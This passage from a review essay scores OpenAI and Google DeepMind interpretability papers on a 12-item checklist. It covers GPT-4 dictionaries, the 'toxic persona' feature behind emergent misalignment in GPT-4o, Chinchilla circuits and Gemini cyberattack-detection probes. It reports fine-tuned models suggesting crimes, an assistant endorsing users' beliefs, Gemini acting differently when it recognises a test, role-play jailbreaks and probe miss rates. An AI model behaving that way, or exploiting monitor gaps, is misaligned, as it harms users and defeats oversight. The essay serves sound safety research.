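‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and ‖v‖₂ is the length of v. If m outputs change equally and the rest stay the same, (‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)² equals m. Removing single numbers from GPT-2's activations, instead of features, gave about 60%, so the features have much narrower effects.

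These two measures come closest to testing whether a person can understand the features, and GPT-4 would probably have done worse on the first. Gao and colleagues write that most features in their GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable, but that a "large fraction" of the examples on which features are active, "especially in GPT-4", don't fit a single concept. They don't say how large the fraction is. In the abstract, they report that all the measures generally improve with dictionary size and then mention GPT-4, so a reader could assume they had applied every measure to GPT-4. In a footnote, they say only that some results come from one type of model.

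### What has followed since 2024

The 2024 paper is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old, but Wang and colleagues went on to use the TopK method for GPT-4o. The paper doesn't cover the instability that Paulo and Belrose later found in TopK features.

Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation." If this work is right, researchers could avoid the errors that a dictionary introduces, and item 6 would often not apply.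 They would still have to report how many neurons they examined and how accurate the descriptions were.

In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after bad advice

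Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find the cause, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before training as an assistant. Then they ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o and through nine misaligned copies, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different subjects and one on insecure computer code. For each feature i they calculated

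Δ(i) = average activity after the bad training − average activity before

and averaged the result over the nine copies. Each feature's number is its rank in this list, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

A feature can become more active without causing anything. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o with the top 1,000 features, adding each feature's direction to the activations at every token. The strengths are fractions of the typical size of an activation. This is the selection written out in the style of a CONSORT flow diagram:

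| Stage | Features kept | Features dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 2.1 million | None |
| Ranked by increase in activity on the 44 questions | 1,000 | About 2,099,000 with smaller increases |
| Steered once each, at strength 0.4 | 40 | 960 that produced less misalignment |
| Steered at up to 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 | 10 | 30 that produced less misalignment while at most 10% of replies were incoherent |
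| Studied in most detail | 1 (feature #10) | 9, described more briefly |

Few interpretability papers give enough information to draw such a table. The table still lacks the reasons for stopping at 40 and at 10, and it doesn't show how many of the 1,000 features had any noticeable effect. If 600 of them made GPT-4o somewhat malicious, feature #10 would be the strongest of many, and "control" in the paper's title would mean less than if only ten had.

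The first cut also selected only features whose activation increased. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that, in four open models, bad training also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A ranking by increases would miss these suppressed features, even if losing them contributed to the misalignment.

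### What feature #10 does

The researchers call feature #10 the "toxic persona". In web pages, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced replies in the style of a cartoon villain, such as one wishing for power over everybody's life and death. Steering the misaligned copies away from it made them less malicious.

The second result is the better evidence, because the researchers chose the features by their effect on the original GPT-4o, not on the copies. But both tests use the same 44 questions as the ranking, so the effect may differ in size on other questions. Wang and colleagues also tested a broader set of prompts and found that different features cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Feature #10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while #31, a sarcasm feature, could produce factual errors.

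They also tested why training would strengthen such a feature. Adding the direction of #10 to the original GPT-4o improved its predictions on every dataset of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost all the correct datasets. This fits their explanation that the model can easily produce bad answers by adopting a villainous character it learned from web text, and that the character's other behaviour comes with it.

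Feature #10 might also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad data made up 25% of a health dataset or 75% of a code dataset. Wang and colleagues report that the feature separates their aligned and misaligned models perfectly, but they had used nine of those misaligned models to choose it. The feature was also not very active in copies trained on answers written by people, though some of those copies gave misaligned and rather incoherent replies. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, but an auditor monitoring only feature #10 would have missed it.

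### The marks

As with the Anthropic papers, these marks are one assessor's judgement, and results on another model earn no credit on items about the closed model.

| Item | GPT-4 dictionary (2024) | GPT-4o personas (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | **0.5.** GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through. Not found: which version | **0.5.** GPT-4o, middle layer, before and after training as an assistant. Not found: which dated version |
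| 2. Claim and assumptions | **0.5.** States what the probe measure assumes, but the abstract blurs which claims concern GPT-4 | **1.** Defines "causally relevant", calls its account "plausible" and lists what made the case easy |
| 3. Case flow | **0.5.** 16 million features, 7% dead, 61 tasks. Not found: how many GPT-4 features people examined | **1.** Counts from 2.1 million features down to ten, with the basis for each cut |
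| 4. Timing | **0.5.** Says that one term of the formula was unexpected. Not found: a prior plan | **0.5.** Says that early results led to changes in the grading. Not found: a prior plan |
| 5. Success rate | **0.** Not found: the share of GPT-4 features that make sense | **0.5.** Criterion and rates, many only in charts. Not found: 95% intervals |
| 6. Tool fidelity | **0.5.** 10% equivalent compute and 98.2% of loss recovered. Not found: the text used for the test | **0.** Not found: any measure of fidelity |
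| 7. Intervention effect | **0.5.** The effect of replacing a whole layer's activations. Not found: the effect of any single GPT-4 feature | **1.** Relative strengths, 44 questions, a limit on incoherence and effects on other behaviour |
| 8. Baselines and nulls | **0.5.** Older autoencoders and raw activations. Not found: random directions or a randomised GPT-4 | **0.5.** Copies trained on correct advice. Not found: steering with random features |
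| 9. Variability | **0.5.** Many dictionary sizes and settings. Not found: a repeat from another random start | **0.5.** Three training runs per dataset in the main test. Not found: a retrained dictionary |
| 10. Label reliability | **0.5.** Admits that many GPT-4 features are unclear. Not found: error rates for them | **0.5.** Tests one label on 30,000 prompts. The team named features after steering with them |
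| 11. Materials | **0.5.** Code, GPT-2 dictionaries and a viewer for GPT-4 features. Not found: a reason for withholding the GPT-4 dictionary | **0.5.** Questions, grading instructions and training data. Not found: a reason for withholding the dictionary |
| 12. Interests and outside checks | **0.5.** OpenAI affiliation and outside readers. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests | **0.5.** OpenAI affiliation and outside readers. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests on GPT-4o |
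| Total | 5.5 out of 12 (46%) | 7 out of 12 (58%) |

Several of these marks are close calls. Both papers lose half a point on item 1 because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o under the same names. A lenient assessor could overlook that, and could also give Gao and colleagues full marks on item 6 because they thought harder about fidelity than most. A stricter assessor could take half a point from Wang and colleagues on item 7 because they report the sizes of the steering effects mainly in charts. The 2024 paper makes no causal claim about single GPT-4 features, so an assessor could also decide that item 7 shouldn't apply to it, which would make its score 5 out of 11, or 45%.

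### Where the papers are strongest and weakest

The strongest item is the case flow for GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues' method for setting steering strength is nearly as good. Unlike Anthropic's circuit-tracing team, they applied one rule to all ten features, using the strongest setting that left at most 10% of replies incoherent. This makes the features comparable and quantifies one side effect, incoherence. Coherent replies can still be worse in other ways, so a test of ordinary skills such as arithmetic would have been useful.

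The label of feature #10 also has unusually good support. The researchers took 15,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and 15,000 harmless prompts, then used another model to pick out the jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play a character without rules. If one of these role-play jailbreaks and one harmless prompt are drawn at random, the feature is more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. If the role-play jailbreak is compared with another kind of jailbreak instead, the feature is more active on the role-play one 93% of the time. But the other nine features have no such test, and one is labeled "misc. fiction/narration", which could fit almost any story.

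Fidelity is the biggest gap in the 2025 paper. Wang and colleagues list the dictionary's training settings in detail, but not how well the dictionary reproduces GPT-4o's activations. They trained it on documents from the base model's training data and applied it to conversations with retrained assistants, where it might fit worse. They cite earlier work in which dictionaries transferred well from base models to assistants, but they could have measured this on GPT-4o. The omission does little harm to the steering results, because steering uses only a feature's direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It matters more for what the team may have missed, since a cause that the dictionary fails to represent can't appear among the 2.1 million candidates.

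Wang and colleagues report no control that steers with random features. Comparing their ten features with the best ten of 1,000 random ones, chosen by the same steps, would show how much the selection itself contributed. They also write that dictionaries helped them progress faster than simpler methods, but give no figures. An earlier paper from OpenAI's interpretability team, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, compares dictionaries with simpler methods for monitoring, and found that combining probes with a plain question to the model worked better than either alone.

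The 2024 paper does not report a success rate, but one would be easy to estimate. OpenAI released a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary, so an outsider could draw 200 features at random and judge how many have a clear meaning. If 90 did, the rate would be 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 52%. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access to a closed model's features.

Small numerical errors are easier to find when authors report the details. Wang and colleagues write that further training on secure code realigned a misaligned model in 35 steps of four examples each, and give the total as 120 examples. Either the total should be 140 or the number of steps should be 30. The error doesn't affect the conclusion.

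### OpenAI's later work

A search for a third paper to score found no full-length OpenAI study of a named production model from late 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest is *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. OpenAI describes the blog's contents as "informal updates", so the post gets no score, for the same reason as Anthropic's short updates. The post also doesn't name the model it studies.

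It does correct a weakness in the earlier method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who both worked on the GPT-4o paper, point out that the features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the first cut may discard the most important ones. They instead estimate each feature's influence on a particular reply:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g measures how the model's loss on the reply changes as the activation changes. A feature's score, δ, is high if the feature is unusually active and makes the reply more likely. The researchers calculate δ for a bad reply and a good reply to the same prompt, and rank features by the difference. This method needs only one model, whereas the older one compares two.

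They tested the new ranking on 35 pairs of replies from a model trained to give wrong health information, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of its top 100 features could steer behaviour than the older ranking's top 100, and the average effect was larger. The charts also show the typical range for random features, the control missing from the GPT-4o paper.

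The same feature came first in both cases. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" and report that steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure must mean percentage points, because the model they steered had shown no misalignment before. They don't give a starting rate for the second figure in the text, so readers can't tell whether it is an absolute or a relative increase.

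Other recent OpenAI research does not use production models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models trained so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest part that can still do a simple task. According to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by mishka-discord, Gao and Mossing accept that such models will never match products like GPT-5, but Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3 within a few years.

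Researchers outside OpenAI have tested the persona explanation on models whose internals they can inspect. Vetter and colleagues found that steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results make the persona explanation for GPT-4o considerably more plausible, although nobody outside OpenAI can check feature #10 itself.

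## Scoring Google DeepMind's papers on Chinchilla and Gemini

Google DeepMind does much of its interpretability research on its open Gemma models, so outsiders can repeat the experiments. Two of its papers study closed models in detail. The first, from 2023, traces how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The second, from January 2026, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used the second paper's findings to build a safeguard into Gemini, its main commercial model.

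### How Chinchilla picks a letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods for tracing circuits would work on Chinchilla, which was a large model at the time, with 70 billion parameters. Researchers had mostly used these methods on tiny networks, such as a version of GPT-2 about 600 times smaller.

The researchers tested Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions with four options, labelled A to D. To answer one, a model has to recognise the right option and then find its letter. The second step is hard for small models. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when scored on the text of the options instead. The full model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

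Chinchilla has 5,200 components (64 attention heads and one MLP in each of 80 layers), and its score for each possible next word is a sum of their contributions. If the correct letter is C, a component's net push towards it is

net push = s(C) − [s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D)] / 4

where s is what the component adds to the score of each letter. Averaged over 128 randomly drawn prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive push. That total leaves out components that push against the correct letter, so it would be wrong to say that the 45 explain 80% of the answer.

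The researchers then used activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on one question, replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on another question, and checked whether Chinchilla gave the second question's answer letter. The patching recovered most of Chinchilla's normal accuracy.

Some of the heads, which the researchers call "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's score. Others attend evenly to all four letters or mostly to a single one.

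### An explanation that held only partly

To find out how the correct letter heads recognise the right letter, the researchers tried simplifying the signals that guide the heads' attention. They could reduce the signals to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "third item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels.

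Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without intervention, so the researchers could learn little about the heads from that test. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use position in a list to some extent, but also something specific to the letters A to D.

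If Lieberum and colleagues had tested only the answer labels A to D, the simpler explanation would have looked complete. They report in the abstract that it is partial. They also describe results they can't explain. For example, when the correct answer was B, patching almost any of the 45 components by itself made the model less likely to choose B. In an informal summary, they write that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", which is fair for finding the components but less so for explaining what the components do.

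The researchers did not include a control in which they patched 45 randomly chosen components, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

### What the Gemini probes classify

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. While the model processes a prompt, a probe estimates whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have another language model check the prompt.

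The researchers compared their new probe designs with older ones and with three Gemini models prompted to do the same job. They deliberately made the test prompts different from the training prompts. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a checker and for the probe they selected for further experiments. It leaves out two test sets of disguised requests.

| Test set | Prompts | Probe's error | Flash's error |
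|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | 33,132 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests with very long code attached | 812 | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 149* | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Legitimate conversations about security | 61* | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack requests | 431* | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attack requests | 231* | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that turn into attack requests | 259* | 26.25% | 13.51% |

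Errors are false alarms in the first four rows and missed attacks in the other three. The numbers with asterisks are the smallest counts that reproduce the published percentages, and they don't appear in the paper.

The paper lists 918, 1,718 and 320 test prompts for the three attack sets, but these numbers don't fit the error rates. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42% of the long attack requests. No whole number of errors out of 1,718 gives that percentage, but 31 out of 231 does. According to an appendix, the team excluded 1,711 of its 2,147 long prompts because they matched requests in the training data. That was the right decision, but the listed sample size seems to be from before the exclusion.

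Seven missed attacks out of 231 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6.1% for the miss rate. With 1,718 prompts, the same rate would have an interval of 2.3% to 4.0%. For the 61 legitimate conversations, the error-rate intervals are about 6% to 22% for the probe and 12% to 31% for Flash, so the probe's apparent advantage could be due to chance.

The paper also doesn't report how common attack requests are in real use. If one in 10,000 requests were an attack, only about 1% of the requests the probe flagged would be attacks.

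### How the weighting changes the winner

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates from all nine test sets into one figure:

test error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₉e₉) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉)

Each e is an error rate. The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions or conversations, and 5 for missed attacks. In an earlier version of the project, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. The researchers changed this because the probes were missing too many attacks, and they publish the results for both versions:

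| Classifier | Test error, earlier weights | Test error, final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

The probe ranks first under the earlier weighting of missed attacks against false alarms, and last under the final one. This is an excellent disclosure because it shows that the ranking depends on the weighting.

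Other parts of the paper are less careful. It says that another of the new probes "outperforms all LLMs", but that probe's test error of 2.50% is higher than Flash's and Pro's. The introduction more accurately calls the best probes comparable to these models. Applying the published formula to the nine published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, instead of the reported 2.04% and 2.64%, so the calculation must include something the paper doesn't explain.

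The main results table has no error bars, though a chart shows 95% intervals for some of the classifiers. The probes' intervals show how much the result would vary if the team again trained 100 versions from different random starts and picked the best one on separate validation data. Flash's intervals reflect only the limited number of test prompts. The two kinds of interval therefore aren't directly comparable, though Kramár and colleagues explain the difference clearly. The probes' intervals should also include the uncertainty from the test prompts.

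Comparisons between probes are better supported. When the researchers resampled the training runs, the selected probe beat the simple linear probes every time. Its win rate was only 51% against a design that Google's AlphaEvolve system had found by generating about 2,500 candidates, so the paper doesn't recommend a single best probe.

### Marks for the two papers

These marks are again one assessor's judgement. The probe paper uses no reconstruction tool and makes no causal claim about Gemini, so items 6 and 7 don't apply to it.

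| Item | Lieberum and colleagues, Chinchilla | Kramár and colleagues, Gemini probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | **1.** Chinchilla 70B, with layer and head numbers | **0.5.** Gemini 2.5 Flash, halfway through. Not found: a clear statement of which version |
| 2. Claim and assumptions | **1.** Limits the claim to the prompts tested and explains how patching can mislead | **0.5.** Lists limitations, but makes conflicting claims about whether probes beat language models |
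| 3. Case flow | **1.** 45 components kept, with plots for all the heads; six topics chosen because Chinchilla did well on them | **0.5.** Counts of training runs, designs and exclusions. Not found: test-set sizes that fit the error rates |
| 4. Timing | **0.5.** Guessed what the heads encode before changing the labels. Not found: when the team fixed its measures | **1.** Set thresholds on separate data, and says that it changed the weights after early results |
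| 5. Success rate | **0.5.** Accuracy after patching, in charts. Not found: 95% intervals | **0.5.** Error rates for nine test sets. Not found: intervals for each set |
| 6. Tool fidelity | **1.** Three dimensions keep 65% to 80% of the variance in the attention signals, with no loss of performance on ordinary questions | **Not applicable** |
| 7. Intervention effect | **0.5.** Patches the original model, with 128 prompts per letter. Not found: effects on other abilities | **Not applicable** |
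| 8. Baselines and nulls | **0.5.** Compares simplified with full attention signals. Not found: patching random components | **0.5.** Older probes and three language models. Not found: a randomised network |
| 9. Variability | **1.** Changed labels, punctuation and introductions | **1.** 100 random starts per design, and tests on a second model |
| 10. Label reliability | **0.5.** Admits that the names are approximate. Not found: error rates for the groups of heads | **0.5.** Security experts labelled many of the prompts. Not found: how often the labels are wrong |
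| 11. Materials | **0.5.** Public questions and an interactive plot. Not found: a reason for withholding the weights | **0.5.** Formulas and training settings. Not found: reasons for withholding the prompts and probes |
| 12. Interests and outside checks | **0.5.** Affiliation and readers of a draft. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests | **0.5.** Affiliation and colleagues' contributions. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests |
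| Total | 8.5 out of 12 (71%) | 6 out of 10 (60%) |

A stricter assessor could take half a point off the Chinchilla paper on item 3 because it doesn't name the six topics. Giving the probe paper only half a point on item 8 is harsh if the aim is only to detect attacks, since the obvious alternative is to check prompts with a language model.

### Other work on Gemini

A search found no other full-length paper on Gemini's activations from 2025 or 2026, so there is no third score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. A company can assess all of these from a model's behaviour, without evidence from its activations.

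In an informal post, Kurzeja and a colleague describe training steering vectors that raised Gemini 1.5's scores on a test of truthfulness by more than 10%. Prompting worked much better on an updated version of Gemini 1.5 than it had before, so steering no longer beat it, and the team ended the project. They call the result largely negative. It shows why readers need to know the exact version of a model and the strength of the baseline.

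In the first of a series of updates from 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini sometimes behaves worse in a test when it recognises that the scenario is artificial, for example because it treats the scenario as a puzzle. The team gives the number of runs, quotes randomly chosen excerpts and says it has no direct causal evidence. The checklist doesn't apply because the team studied Gemini's written reasoning. Outsiders would still struggle to repeat the analysis on other companies' models, because the team could read full reasoning only for Gemini and got summaries for Claude and GPT. A later update, listed on Engels's page, makes a claim about training rather than activations. It attributes many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

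### Publishing on Gemma instead

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes its successor, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. It includes cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for circuit tracing, as well as tools adapted to chat models. Anthropic also releases tools for open models, but Google DeepMind can release both the tools and the models they are used to study.

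*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) is a recent example of this approach. DiffusionGemma writes text by refining a whole block over several rounds, instead of one word at a time. The paper examines whether people can interpret the information passed between rounds. The team has also published code for measuring how much computation a model can do without writing anything readable.

Google DeepMind has also published negative results. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training data, and the team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The report consists of short pieces that the team didn't consider suitable for a paper, so these results might never have appeared under ordinary publishing habits.

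A month earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had also found that probes built on sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines, and had noted how few such negative results existed. Its code is public, so anyone can rerun it. A tool that classifies prompts badly may still help researchers discover something they weren't looking for, so neither result shows that sparse autoencoders are useless. But a company that wants to monitor prompts should try a simple probe first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith co-wrote, likewise argues for measuring progress on practical tasks.

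### How much Gemma can show about Gemini

Work on an open model can expose problems in research on a closed one. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Their linear probe had a median of 0.814, but the earlier study had reached 0.944 with a similarly simple method.

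The researchers attribute the gap to a training set-up designed for much larger probes. The same set-up may have weakened the linear probes in the Gemini comparison, so the new designs' advantage over them may be smaller than reported. Readers could not have discovered this from the Gemini results alone, because nobody outside Google can train a competing probe on Gemini's activations.

A smaller open model may lack the ability being studied, as the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla did. Even if it has the ability, results may not carry over to a closed model. A standard attention probe, which learns which words to give more weight, had the highest median score on Gemma but ranked ninth of 16 classifiers on Gemini. The Gemini tests included much longer prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the data.

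Some readers don't notice which model a result is about. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as tools for interpreting Gemini 3, but Google DeepMind trained it on Gemma 3. A company could prevent such mistakes by stating prominently which closed models, if any, it has tested.

Publishing results on Gemma is clearly better than publishing on Gemini alone for outsiders who want to check a method, but Gemma results are a poor substitute for Gemini results when judging whether Gemini itself is safe. Google DeepMind could partly address this by training the same kinds of probe on both models with identical prompts and publishing both sets of error rates. Outsiders could then reproduce the Gemma results, and the comparison would show how well results on Gemma predict results on Gemini.
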